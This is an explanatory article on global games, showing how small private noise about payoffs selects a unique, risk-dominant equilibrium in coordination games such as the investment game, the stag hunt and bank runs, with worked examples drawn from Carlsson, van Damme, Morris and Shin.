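# Global games: how small private uncertainty selects one equilibrium in coordination games

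## Why can the same coordination game end in different ways?

In a coordination game, people do best by acting alike. For example, traders who attack a weak currency together may bring it down, while a trader who attacks alone loses money. Such games often have more than one stable outcome, and standard game theory does not settle which will occur. In a global game, the payoffs of a coordination game are drawn at random from a range of possibilities, and each player observes them with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that in games with two players and two actions, only one way of playing remains as the error shrinks to zero. Other economists, above all Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, then applied the idea to currency attacks and bank runs.

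### The investment game

Two people, called the players, each decide whether to put money into a risky project without consulting each other. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action, which here is either "invest" or "stay out". Staying out pays 0. Investing pays θ (the Greek letter theta) if the other player also invests, and θ − 1 if the other stays out. The number θ, called the state, measures how good the project is. *Global Games*, a survey of the field by Morris and Shin (2000), works through this example, which they took from Carlsson and van Damme.

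| A player's payoff | Other invests | Other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

A best response is a strategy that earns a player the most given the other player's strategy. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

Suppose for now that both players know θ exactly. If θ is above 1, investing pays more than 0 even for a player who does it alone, so both invest. If θ is below 0, investing loses money even if the other player invests too, so both stay out. In both cases each player has a dominant action, meaning one that is best whatever the other player does. If θ is between 0 and 1, each player does best by matching the other, so there are two equilibria, one in which both invest and one in which neither does.

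Take θ = 0.4. If both invest, each gets 0.4, and a player who pulled out would give that up and get 0. If neither invests, each gets 0, and a player who went in alone would lose 0.6. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that anyone who deviates alone ends up strictly worse off. (There is a third equilibrium, in which each player invests with probability 0.6. It leaves both players indifferent between their two actions, so it is not strict.)

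Joint investment is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it gives both players more than staying out does. Staying out is risk-dominant, by a criterion that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed in a 1988 book. In a game of this size, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. That product is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for joint investment and 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for staying out.

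Because the game is symmetric, we can get the same answer more simply by supposing that a player thinks the other is equally likely to invest or stay out. The expected payoff from investing is then 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.1, so the player stays out. More generally, investing is worthwhile only if the player thinks the chance of the other investing is at least 1 − θ. Risk dominance therefore favours investing when θ is above 1/2 and staying out when it is below. Payoff dominance favours investing whenever θ is above 0, so the two criteria disagree when θ is between 0 and 1/2.

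### Why refinements leave both equilibria standing

Nash defended his concept by arguing that a rational prediction should be unique, and that players who know the prediction should have no reason to depart from it. Van Damme (2002) observes in *Strategic Equilibrium* that this defence requires a theory that picks out one equilibrium in every game. Theorists did develop refinements of Nash equilibrium, which are extra conditions that rule out some equilibria. For example, refinements can rule out a Nash equilibrium in which a shop keeps a rival out of town by threatening a price war that would ruin them both. This equilibrium is unconvincing because the shop would not want to carry out the threat if the rival came anyway.

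Equilibrium refinements don't rule out either equilibrium in the investment game. In one common kind, the analyst assumes that each player does the wrong thing with some tiny probability ε, and keeps an equilibrium only if the players would still want to follow it. Both equilibria pass this test when θ = 0.4. A player who expects the other to invest except for such slips gets 0.4 − ε from investing, which is still more than the 0 from staying out. A player who expects the other to stay out except for slips gets −0.6 + ε from investing, which is still less than 0.

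The same thing happens with any strict equilibrium, because deviating lowers a player's payoff by a definite amount, which a small enough disturbance cannot outweigh. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) extends this point to every established refinement, including the most demanding one then available, the stability concept of Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. Staying out withstands larger slips than investing (up to 0.6, against 0.4), but a test that uses only vanishingly small slips cannot distinguish the two.

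### The stag hunt

Jean-Jacques Rousseau described an earlier version of the same problem in his *Discourse on Inequality*, where early humans hunt a deer. Each man had to keep to his post for the hunt to succeed, but if a hare came within reach, he would chase it and care little that his companions lost their deer.

In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to two hunters who each choose between stag and hare. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does, two who go after the stag get 4 each, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either expects only 2 from the stag, and so takes the hare. Skyrms concludes that rational players can still reach the better equilibrium, but that they need a measure of trust to do it.

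The stag hunt is the investment game in different units. Adding 1 − θ to every payoff in the investment game doesn't change which action is better. Not investing is then worth 1 − θ, which matches hunting hare. Investing is worth 1 if both players invest and 0 if only one does, which matches hunting stag. Dividing Skyrms's payoffs by 4 makes a hare worth 0.75, which corresponds to θ = 0.25.

Rousseau's own hunters leave their posts because they scarcely think about the future, not because they have worked out that the others might leave first. Carlsson and van Damme acknowledge that their analysis credits the players with far more rationality than Rousseau did. The modern game keeps his setting but assumes players who reason about what the others will do. It also describes many other situations, such as two men rowing a boat, which was David Hume's example, or traders deciding whether to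 bring goods to a market that is worth visiting only if others come too.

### How theorists chose an equilibrium before 1993

Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), suggested that people can coordinate on a focal point, an outcome that each expects the others to find obvious. He thought a husband and wife who lose each other in a department store have a good chance of meeting, because some place will strike each of them as obvious to both. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* gives a starker example. Two people each name a whole number of dollars out of $100. Each receives the amount they named if the total is no more than $100, and otherwise both get nothing. Each of the 101 ways of dividing the full sum is an equilibrium, yet many people would name $50.

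The same article objects that prominence alone does not give a player a reason to choose anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) explains the difficulty for the couple in the store. The husband should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that his wife will go there. She will go only if she is confident enough that he will, which depends on what she thinks he expects of her, and so on. This reasoning has no fixed starting point unless something outside the payoffs supplies one.

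The equilibrium that pays more is an obvious candidate for a focal point in the investment game. Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining supports it. If the players could talk, they would persuade each other to invest, and since both can see this, they don't need to talk. Carlsson and van Damme objected that this argument came close to assuming that a group reasons as one person, when the question was what each individual should do. As a counterexample, they offered a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. They expected many people to hesitate, even after a chance to talk. In units of $100,000, the bet is the investment game with θ = 0.1, and accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept too.

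In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten proposed a procedure meant to select one equilibrium in every game. They derived risk dominance from an account of how expectations form. In this account, an outside observer does not know how likely each player thinks the other is to invest, so the observer treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Since a player invests when that probability is above 1 − θ, the observer forecasts that each player will invest with probability θ. The players then adopt this forecast as their first belief about each other and respond to it. At θ = 0.4, each player gives the other a 40% chance of investing but would invest only if that chance were above 60%, so both stay out.

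Nothing in the game justifies the observer's assumption that all those probabilities are equally plausible, and Carlsson and van Damme called this way of modelling the players' thoughts more or less ad hoc. With three or more players, similar procedures also stop giving the same answer. Harsanyi and Selten themselves ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance, though they knew the ranking was hard to justify, so their full theory selects investing at θ = 0.4.

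Economists who studied financial crises had mostly left the choice of equilibrium open. The classic case is the bank run. Morris and Shin's *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (2001) uses a simplified version of a model by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig. A bank puts deposits into a slow project whose log return, r, is between 0 and 1. A depositor with no urgent need for cash gets a utility of 0 by withdrawing early. Waiting gives r minus the fraction of such depositors who withdraw, because selling off the project early is costly. Waiting is therefore better if nobody else withdraws, since it gives r, but worse if everybody else does, since it gives r − 1. These are the payoffs of the investment game, with the other depositors in place of the second player.

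The usual explanation for why a run starts on one day and not another was a "sunspot", the economists' name for an event that doesn't affect payoffs but shifts everyone's beliefs together. Morris and Shin object that this leaves the shift unexplained. It also gives no theoretical reason why crises should strike weak banks or weak economies more often than strong ones, although modellers could assume that they do, and often did.

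Multiple equilibria also make it harder to evaluate policies. Suppose the bank charges a 10% penalty on early withdrawals. The game then has two equilibria when r is between about −0.11 and 0.89, instead of between 0 and 1. At a return of 0.95, the penalty rules out a run. At a return of 0.5, both equilibria remain, and we can't tell from the model whether the penalty made a run less likely.

### What the players know about each other

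Modellers had assumed for convenience that the state is common knowledge and that, in equilibrium, each player is certain what the others will do. Morris and Shin traced the multiple equilibria to these two assumptions. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Every student in a class may privately know that the instructor will be late, but this becomes common knowledge only when one of them says it aloud in front of the rest. In the investment game as described so far, θ is common knowledge, so each player is sure of the payoffs and sure that the other is too. This allows their beliefs to coordinate on either equilibrium.

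The alternative is a game of incomplete information, in which some players do not fully know the rules, most often the payoffs. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) gives the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Each firm has to guess the other's costs, then what the other guesses about its own, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by imagining a lottery that fixes all the unknowns before play begins. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only part of the result. From the odds and that partial view, a player can work out a belief about the payoffs, about the other player's belief, and so on as far as needed. A global game has this form. The result of the lottery is θ, and each player sees a private, slightly inaccurate reading of it.

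Working out the effect of that inaccuracy requires two more ideas. The first is that a game has strategic complementarities if an action becomes more attractive as more players take it. For example, one player's decision to invest raises the other's return from investing from θ − 1 to θ. The second is the iterated elimination of dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if some alternative does better whatever the others do. The analyst removes all dominated strategies, then any that have become dominated as a result, and repeats this until no dominated strategies remain.

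Suppose the project is worth 1.2 to Ann and 0.4 to Bob, and both know these values. Ann earns at least 0.2 by investing, whatever Bob does, so staying out is dominated for her and we can eliminate it. Bob has no dominant action at first, but now that he is certain Ann will invest, he gets 0.4 by joining her and 0 by staying out. We can therefore eliminate staying out for him too, which leaves joint investment as the only outcome.

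When the project is worth 0.4 to both, elimination removes neither action, because each is best against something the other player might do. Van Damme gives the general rule that a game with strategic complementarities has a lowest and a highest equilibrium, and elimination removes only what lies outside them. In the investment game these are "neither invests" and "both invest", so nothing lies outside. Elimination can remove more when each player has only a private reading of θ, because a player whose reading is above 1 is in Ann's position, and one whose reading is a little lower is in a position like Bob's.

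## How does a little private noise leave only one equilibrium?

When each player has only a private reading of θ, iterated elimination leaves one strategy: invest if the reading is above 1/2 and stay out if it is below. The elimination starts at the extreme readings, where a player's choice does not depend on what the other player does, and proceeds inwards.

### What a signal tells a player

Ann and Bob play the investment game once, and neither sees θ. Each sees a private signal, x, which equals θ plus an error. The two errors are independent draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma), and both players know this. With σ = 0.1, about two thirds of signals fall within 0.1 of θ. Payoffs still depend on θ itself, so a player who invests because of a misleading signal bears the loss.

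Suppose every real value of θ is equally likely before the signals arrive. After seeing her signal x, Ann believes that θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ. Bob's signal is θ plus his own independent error, so she believes that it is also centred on x, but with the larger standard deviation √2σ, because the variances of independent errors add. With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.14.

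Equal weights on an infinite line cannot add up to 1, so the players' starting belief is an improper prior rather than a true probability distribution. This causes no problem here because the players act only after seeing their signals, and their beliefs after seeing them are ordinary normal distributions. Morris and Shin point out that the argument uses only these later beliefs.

Theorists can also avoid the improper prior. In their stag hunt paper, Carlsson and van Damme draw the unknown payoff from a uniform distribution on an interval wider than the range from 0 to 1, and they limit the size of the errors. Unless a signal falls close to the ends of that interval, it leads to the same beliefs about the other player's signal as it would under the improper prior.

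Another option is to start from a more realistic prior and let the errors shrink. Suppose both players initially believe that θ is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. We can calculate their updated beliefs using the formulas in Muhamet Yildiz's MIT lecture slides on global games (2024). With σ = 0.1, a player whose signal is 0.8 estimates θ at 0.792 and sees a 52% chance that the other's signal is lower. With σ = 0.01, the estimate is 0.7999 and the chance is 50.2%, close to the 0.8 and 50% that the improper prior would give. Morris and Shin prove that with any smooth prior that gives weight to every θ, the cutoff approaches 1/2 as σ approaches 0.

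### The best reply to a cutoff

Suppose Bob follows a threshold strategy with cutoff k, which means that he invests if his signal is above k and otherwise stays out. Ann, whose signal is x, thinks he will stay out with probability Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)). Here Φ (capital phi) stands for the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below the number in brackets. Investing pays her θ, minus 1 if Bob stays out. Since she expects θ to be x, her expected gain from investing is

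x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

This gain rises with x because a higher signal means that the project is probably better and that Bob's signal is more likely to be above his cutoff. The gain falls as k rises, because a higher cutoff makes Bob less likely to join her.

Suppose σ = 0.1 and Bob invests only when his signal is above 1. If Ann's signal is 0.9, there is a 24% chance that Bob's is above 1, and her expected gain from investing is 0.9 − 0.76 = 0.14. She should invest, even though Bob will probably stay out. If her signal is 0.7, the chance that he invests is below 2% and her expected gain is 0.7 − 0.98 = −0.28, so she should stay out.

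Somewhere between 0.7 and 0.9 is a signal at which Ann is indifferent. Morris and Shin write b(k) for this signal, the value of x that solves

x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

Each k has exactly one solution, because the gain always rises with x. Ann's best response to a cutoff of k is therefore a threshold strategy with cutoff b(k). With σ = 0.1, b(1) is about 0.85.

### Elimination from both ends

A strategy in this game assigns an action to every possible signal, so we can eliminate actions signal by signal. We eliminate an action at a given signal if the other action has a higher expected payoff against every strategy the opponent might still use.

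A player with a signal above 1 expects to gain from investing even if the other player never invests, so in the first round we eliminate staying out at every such signal. Likewise, we eliminate investing at every signal below 0.

In the second round, Ann knows that Bob will invest at signals above 1, but he might do anything at signals between 0 and 1. If she invests, her worst case is that he stays out at all of them, which amounts to a cutoff of 1. We have just seen that investing is still her better choice when her signal is above 0.85. Because of strategic complementarities, it is also better against every other strategy Bob has left, including those that switch back and forth between the two actions. Ann will therefore never stay out at a signal above 0.85, and by the same reasoning neither will Bob. In the third round, Bob's most cautious remaining strategy has a cutoff of 0.85, and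 Ann's best response to it has a cutoff of about 0.75.

The same steps work from the other end. Investing is most attractive to Ann if Bob invests at every signal where it has not yet been ruled out, which means every signal above 0. Even then, she does better to stay out if her signal is below b(0), which is about 0.15. In the next round, this bound rises to about 0.25.

| Round (σ = 0.1) | Both stay out below | Both invest above |
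|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

To see why the bounds cannot stop before they reach 0.5, write x for b(k) and rearrange the equation that defines it:

k − x = √2σ Φ⁻¹(x).

Φ⁻¹(x), the inverse of Φ, is positive when x is above 1/2, negative when x is below 1/2, and zero only at 1/2. So the best response to any cutoff above 1/2 is a lower cutoff, though never one below 1/2. The upper bound therefore keeps falling toward the only fixed point of b, meaning the only cutoff that is its own best response, which is 1/2. The lower bound rises to the same number. A player whose signal is exactly 1/2 is indifferent, so either action may survive there.

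A player whose signal is at the other's cutoff thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower, and so expects the other to invest with probability 1/2. Investing is then worth x − 1/2, which is zero only at the fixed point, x = 1/2. The size of the error doesn't matter, because a larger σ spreads the other player's possible signals equally in both directions.

Yildiz uses this observation to shorten the proof. In a game like this one, the lowest and highest equilibria that survive elimination are both symmetric threshold strategies. Since only one cutoff satisfies the indifference condition, the two must be the same equilibrium, and no other can lie between them.

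### How strong the conclusion is

The elimination assumes only that Ann and Bob avoid dominated strategies, expect each other to do so, and so on through the rounds. They don't have to expect to play an equilibrium. Van Damme (1990), in *On dominance solvable games and equilibrium selection theories*, traces the view that rational play requires this elimination back to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. He reports a consensus that removing strictly dominated strategies should not affect the analysis, but notes that theorists disagree about removing weakly dominated ones, which are never better than some alternative but sometimes just as good. The strategies removed in the investment game are strictly dominated. Every Nash equilibrium survives the elimination of strictly dominated strategies, so a game in which only one strategy per player survives has only one equilibrium.

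The number of rounds does depend on σ. With σ = 0.01, the upper bound falls only from 1 to 0.97 in the second round, and it takes roughly ninety rounds, instead of eleven, to reach 0.52. More precise signals require longer chains of reasoning about what the other player will do. Morris and Shin accept that this may seem daunting, but they show that a player who simply treats the other's choice as a coin toss will arrive at the same cutoff.

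A unique equilibrium also doesn't guarantee that the players coordinate. For a given θ, each player invests with probability 1 − Φ((1/2 − θ)/σ), independently of the other. If θ is 0.4 and σ is 0.1, that probability is about 16%. Both players then stay out about 71% of the time and both invest less than 3% of the time. In the remaining 27% of cases, one of them invests alone and loses 0.6. With σ = 0.01, both almost always stay out at this θ, and the noise causes mismatches only when θ is very close to 1/2.

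### What changes when the noise is exactly zero

If σ is 0, both players see θ itself and the multiple equilibria return. Suppose Bob invests whenever θ is above 0.8. Ann is certain that he will invest when θ is 0.81 and that he won't when it is 0.79, so she does the same in each case. Her best response is therefore the same cutoff, and this holds for any cutoff between 0 and 1. Less orderly rules are equilibria too, as long as both players follow the same one.

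Noise matters because a player near the cutoff cannot be certain what the other will do. The best response to a cutoff of 0.8 is about 0.72 with σ = 0.1, 0.789 with σ = 0.01, and 0.799 with σ = 0.001. As the noise shrinks, each cutoff between 0 and 1 comes closer to being its own best response, but for any positive σ only 1/2 is. Even a very small gap between k and b(k) is enough to rule out the other cutoffs, because the elimination can run for as many rounds as necessary.

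The game has one equilibrium when the noise is very small but infinitely many when there is no noise. Whether the common-knowledge version is therefore a poor guide to real situations depends on how well the noise describes what people do not know about each other.

### How distant dominance regions affect play

A player with a signal of 0.6 is almost certain that θ is in the range where either action could be best. With σ = 0.1, the chance that θ is above 1 is about 3 in 100,000. The player still invests because of what players would do at signals above 1.

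A player with a signal just below 1 invests because the other player may well have a signal above 1. A player with a slightly lower signal invests because the other may well have one just below 1, and this reasoning continues down to 1/2. Similar reasoning for staying out starts from signals below 0, where players certainly stay out, and continues up to 1/2. Carlsson and van Damme call this the "remote influence" of the dominance regions on the signals in between.

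Carlsson and van Damme illustrate this with Rousseau's hunters. Suppose the stag hunt succeeds only if everyone takes part, and each hunter makes their own estimate of how many hares are in the forest. A hunter who sees very many hares will leave the hunt whatever the others do. One who sees slightly fewer thinks it likely that someone else has seen enough to leave, and so leaves too. The same reasoning can repeat at lower and lower estimates, down to one at which nobody believes that hares alone would justify giving up the stag. If all the hunters saw the same count, and knew that they did, they would have no such doubts about what the others had seen, and the reasoning would not begin.

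Both dominance regions are necessary. Suppose joint investment were always at least slightly profitable, however low θ was, so that staying out was never dominant. Investing at every signal would then be an equilibrium. Elimination from above would still show that players invest at signals above about 1/2, but nothing would rule out investment at lower signals.

### The premises

The proof relies on six conditions:

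- Players consider it possible that θ is high enough to make investing dominant, and also that it is low enough to make staying out dominant.
- The game has strategic complementarities, which allow us to check only the most cautious and the boldest strategies that remain. Investing also becomes more attractive when θ is higher.
- Each player's error is private, but the signals are correlated because both contain the same θ. Ann's signal therefore tells her something about Bob's.
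- Public information about θ, including the shared prior, is weak compared with the private signals. A strong prior would tell Ann whether her own signal was probably too high or too low, and she would no longer think Bob's was equally likely to be on either side of it (see "How much public information brings several equilibria back?").
- The signals come from outside the game. Nobody learns about θ from a market price or a policy that itself depends on what players or the authorities know (see "What happens when prices, policies and past attacks reveal information?").
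- The players move once and at the same time, so neither can wait to see what the other does.

Theorists can relax some of these conditions. For example, Morris and Shin describe a bank-run model by Itay Goldstein and Ady Pauzner that satisfies only a weaker form of the complementarity condition. Goldstein and Pauzner still found a unique equilibrium, but they assumed uniformly distributed errors. Morris and Shin did not know whether the full result would hold for other distributions.

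The assumption that signals are correlated is much harder to drop. Carlsson and van Damme show this with another version of the stag hunt, in which each hunter has a small chance ε of coming across a hare, independently of the others. A hunter who meets a hare always chases it. The others must decide whether to stay at their posts. Staying takes effort equivalent to λ, which is between 0 and 1, and a share of the stag is worth 1. If all n hunters are needed to catch the stag, staying is an equilibrium when the chance that none of the other hunters meets a hare, (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹, is at least λ. If ε is 1% and λ is 0.9, this holds for up to eleven hunters.

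But giving up the stag hunt is also an equilibrium, since a lone hunter can't catch a stag, so the uncertainty about hares has not selected either outcome. A hunter who meets no hare learns nothing about what the others have met, so the argument can't move from one signal to neighbouring ones. Harsanyi showed in 1973 that small independent disturbances to payoffs can justify nearly any equilibrium of a typical game. Carlsson and van Damme concluded that whether to model uncertainty as correlated or independent has to depend on the situation. Correlation is natural for investors who study the same project, but not for people who differ only in their private tastes or luck (see "Is uniqueness a product of the kind of uncertainty assumed?").

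### Where the argument came from

The idea of selecting an equilibrium by adding a little uncertainty to a game is older than global games. Carlsson and van Damme trace it to a 1953 article by Nash on bargaining, in which two people must agree on how to divide something and many divisions are equilibria. Nash made the amount to be divided slightly uncertain, then let that uncertainty shrink to zero. Only the division with the largest product of losses from deviating was certain to be a limit of the equilibria of these uncertain games. Risk dominance also selects the equilibrium with the largest such product.

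The chain of reasoning resembles Schelling's work on nuclear war. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) considered two sides that each have some small reason to strike first and may also fear that the other will strike out of fear. He asked whether rational calculation based on these fears could multiply a small initial probability of attack. Morris and Shin observe that a "grain of doubt" about the other player has similarly large effects in a global game, and they credit the link with Schelling to van Damme's *Equilibrium selection in team games* (1996).

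Carlsson and van Damme developed their approach in a series of discussion papers at Tilburg University, beginning with *Global Payoff Uncertainty and Risk Dominance* (1989) and continuing with *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1990). Also in 1989, Ariel Rubinstein published his electronic mail game, in which two players' messages may get lost. Carlsson and van Damme recognised a similar action at a distance in that game.

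Carlsson and van Damme's 1991 stag hunt paper extended the method to more than two players for one class of games. Their main article, published in *Econometrica* in September 1993, identified the equilibrium that survives in two-player, two-action games as the risk-dominant one.

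## Which equilibrium survives, and is it the best one?

Carlsson and van Damme proved in 1993 that the noise selects the risk-dominant equilibrium in games with two players and two actions. The result for the investment game is one case of this theorem. The risk-dominant equilibrium often gives the players lower payoffs than another equilibrium would.

### Any game with two players and two actions

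A two-player, two-action game has eight payoffs, one for each player in each of the four outcomes. Only θ was uncertain in the investment game, but in the general theorem all eight payoffs may be uncertain, and each player observes them with small errors. As the noise vanishes, iterated elimination leaves one way of playing. If the true payoffs allow only one Nash equilibrium, the players play it. If there are two strict equilibria, they play the risk-dominant one. Morris and Shin stress that neither the distribution of the noise nor the players' prior belief affects this result.

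The theorem's technical conditions are mild. In his lecture notes, Yildiz assumes that payoffs change smoothly with the state and that the errors are bounded and independent of the state. The two players' errors may be correlated, but not perfectly. The actual game must also be connected to a dominance region. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this connection as a continuous curve of possible games along which the same equilibrium stays risk-dominant. The elimination can then proceed along the curve, as it did from 1 down to 1/2 in the investment game.

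Suppose Ann, but not Bob, must pay a fee of 0.2 to invest. A fifty-fifty belief about the other player's action no longer identifies the risk-dominant equilibrium, because it would give Ann and Bob different answers, so we again compare the products of their losses from deviating. If both invest, Ann would lose θ − 0.2 by staying out and Bob would lose θ. If both stay out, Ann would lose 1.2 − θ by investing and Bob would lose 1 − θ. The two products are equal at θ = 0.6, where both are 0.24. Joint investment is risk-dominant above 0.6, and staying out is risk-dominant below it. Ann's fee therefore makes Bob more cautious too, although his payoffs have not changed.

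Daisuke Oyama gives a short proof of the result in his 2024 lecture slides. Suppose Ann invests when her signal is above a, and Bob invests when his is above b. Call Bob's signal minus Ann's the gap. With a flat prior, a player's own signal doesn't help predict the gap, so Ann and Bob agree on how likely each size of gap is. When Ann's signal is exactly a, Bob invests if the gap is more than b − a. When Bob's signal is exactly b, Ann invests if the gap is less than b − a. Exactly one of these conditions holds for any gap, so the probability Ann assigns to Bob investing and the probability Bob assigns to Ann investing add up to 1.

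Each player must also be indifferent at their own cutoff. Ann is indifferent when the chance that Bob invests is 1.2 − θ, and Bob is indifferent when the chance that Ann invests is 1 − θ. As the noise shrinks, both cutoffs approach the same θ, where these two chances must add up to 1, so θ is again 0.6. Ann then needs a 60% chance that Bob will invest, and Bob needs a 40% chance that Ann will. Small differences between the cutoffs produce these unequal beliefs. With normal errors and σ = 0.1, Ann's cutoff is about 0.615 and Bob's about 0.585. With σ = 0.01, they are about 0.602 and 0.598.

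Morris and Shin point out that the theorem combines two results: only one way of playing survives, and it is the same for every noise distribution. The second result can fail when players have more actions or when there are many players in unequal positions (see "Does the shape of the noise decide the outcome in larger games?").

### A player's rank among many

Banks and currencies involve far more than two people, so Morris and Shin extend the investment game to a continuum of players, meaning so many that no single one affects the total. Investing now pays θ − 1 + l, where l is the share of the others who invest, and staying out still pays 0. The cutoff is again 1/2, but a player now has to form a belief about l, which can take any value from 0 to 1.

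If everyone uses the same cutoff, a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff knows that the others who invest are those with higher signals. The number of others who invest therefore depends on how the player's signal ranks among all the signals. With a flat prior, the value of the signal gives no hint about whether the player's error was high or low. The errors come independently from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely.

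Carlsson and van Damme used this argument in their stag hunt paper. In a group of three, one player has the lowest error, one the middle and one the highest, so each player has a 1/3 chance of each rank. It is therefore equally likely that none, one or both of the others have higher signals. In a group of n, each rank has probability 1/n. With a continuum of players, the share of others with higher signals is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1.

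Morris and Shin (2002), in *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty*, work through a version with uniformly distributed errors, which makes the arithmetic easy. Suppose every error lies between −ε and ε, with all values equally likely, and a player's signal equals the cutoff k. The player then believes that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from k − ε to k + ε. For each such θ, the share of players with signals above k is

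l = (θ − k + ε)/2ε.

This share rises linearly from 0 at the bottom of the range to 1 at the top, so it is uniformly distributed too. If k is 0.5 and ε is 0.1, a quarter of the players invest when θ is 0.45. If ε is 0.01, a quarter invest when θ is 0.495. In both cases, the player at the cutoff thinks there is a 25% chance that θ is lower and that fewer than a quarter of the players will invest.

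As ε approaches 0, players become almost certain of the payoffs, but a player at the cutoff remains just as unsure how many others will invest. Morris and Shin use Douglas Hofstadter's phrase "reverberant doubt" for this kind of uncertainty, in which a small doubt about others grows into a large one.

### The Laplacian rule

These beliefs lead to a simple rule for a player who must choose:

1. Estimate θ from the signal.
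2. Assume that every participation rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely.
3. Take the action with the higher expected payoff.

Morris and Shin call the belief in the second step Laplacian, after Pierre-Simon Laplace's principle that we should treat events as equally likely when we have no reason to favour any of them. In the investment game, the average participation rate under this belief is 1/2. Investing is therefore worth x − 1/2 to a player with signal x, which gives the cutoff x = 1/2.

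Morris and Shin prove that the rule works for a broad class of games with two actions and a continuum of players who all have the same payoff function. Write π(l, x) for what a player with signal x gains by taking the action instead of refraining, when a share l of the others take it. They make five assumptions about this gain:

- A1: The gain never falls when more of the others take the action.
- A2: The gain never falls when the state is higher.
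- A3: There is exactly one state, θ*, at which the gain averages zero over all participation rates.
- A4: At low enough signals the gain is negative whatever the others do, and at high enough signals it is positive whatever they do.
- A5: The expected gain changes smoothly with the signal and with the player's belief about participation. The payoff itself may jump, for example when a project succeeds only if enough people join.

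Their Proposition 2.1 adds a flat prior and lets payoffs depend directly on a player's own signal. Only one strategy then survives iterated elimination, which is to take the action when the signal is above θ* and refrain when it is below. This holds for noise of any size and any continuous distribution, symmetric or not.

The proof begins with the elimination from both ends, which leaves a highest and a lowest possible cutoff. A player whose signal equals either of these must be indifferent when everyone else uses the same cutoff. Because of the uniform rank belief, that player's expected gain is the average of π over all participation rates,

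∫₀¹ π(l, x) dl.

By A3, this average is zero only at θ*. The highest and lowest cutoffs must therefore both equal θ*, so no other cutoff survives. Morris and Shin's result for smooth priors and shrinking noise extends to these games, including when payoffs depend on θ. That extension needs a slightly stronger form of A4 and noise with a finite average.

A1 matters most at the cutoff. If a player's gain at θ* fell as participation rose over some range, a common cutoff of θ* would not be an equilibrium for at least one noise distribution.

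The uniform belief is correct only for a player exactly at the cutoff. With σ = 0.1, a player whose signal is 0.6 should expect about 76% of the others to invest, which makes investing worth 0.36. Under the Laplacian rule, which uses an average of 50%, investing is worth only 0.1, but the rule still leads to the right action. Above the cutoff, the project looks better and participation is likely to exceed 50%, so the rule only understates a positive gain. Below the cutoff, it understates a loss. Morris and Shin value the rule as a shortcut that lets an economist find the equilibrium without going through the rounds of elimination, not as an account of how people reason in these games.

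The shortcut can contradict intuition. In a lecture in January 2000, the economist Lawrence Summers asked his audience to imagine that each of them had lent him $10. Those who left their money in would earn $1 if he stayed solvent and lose the $10 if he went bankrupt. Those who withdrew would neither gain nor lose. Summers thought that if he could stay solvent with up to a third of them withdrawing, the equilibrium in which everyone stays seemed much more robust than the one in which everyone withdraws.

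Morris and Shin found the opposite when they added small private differences between the lenders. The loan pays off only if at least two thirds of them stay, and a lender who considers every participation rate equally likely puts the chance of that at 1/3. Staying then has an expected value of 1/3 × $1 − 2/3 × $10, a loss of about $6.33, so everyone withdraws. With $10 at risk, staying would be worthwhile only if the possible gain exceeded $20. Summers was right that a borrower who can survive more withdrawals is safer, but with these payoffs lenders would stay only if the borrower needed fewer than one in eleven of them to stay.

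### Four answers to a three-player stag hunt

With two players, the global game selects the same equilibrium as older methods based on comparing risks. Carlsson and van Damme showed that the two approaches usually select different equilibria with three or more players. In a stag hunt with three players, each hunter chooses between stag and hare. A hunter who chooses hare gets s for certain, where s is between 0 and 1. A hunter who chooses stag gets 1 if all three choose it and nothing otherwise.

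In the global game, each hunter sees s with a small private error. A hunter at the cutoff believes that zero, one or two of the others are equally likely to hunt the stag. The stag therefore pays off with probability 1/3, so the hunters choose hare when s is above 1/3. This follows from Carlsson and van Damme's result for n players, that the cutoff is the average payoff from the risky action when every number of other participants is equally likely. They proved it for a uniform prior and independent, identically distributed errors, and left open how far it depends on those assumptions.

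Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance gives a different cutoff. Their outside observer now supposes that each hunter expects the other two to act together, which leads to the same forecast as with two players: each hunter will choose the stag with probability 1 − s. The hunters adopt this forecast but treat one another's choices as independent. The stag is then worth (1 − s)², and the hunters prefer hare when s exceeds (1 − s)², which happens above about 0.38. (This is their risk comparison alone, without the priority they gave to payoff dominance.)

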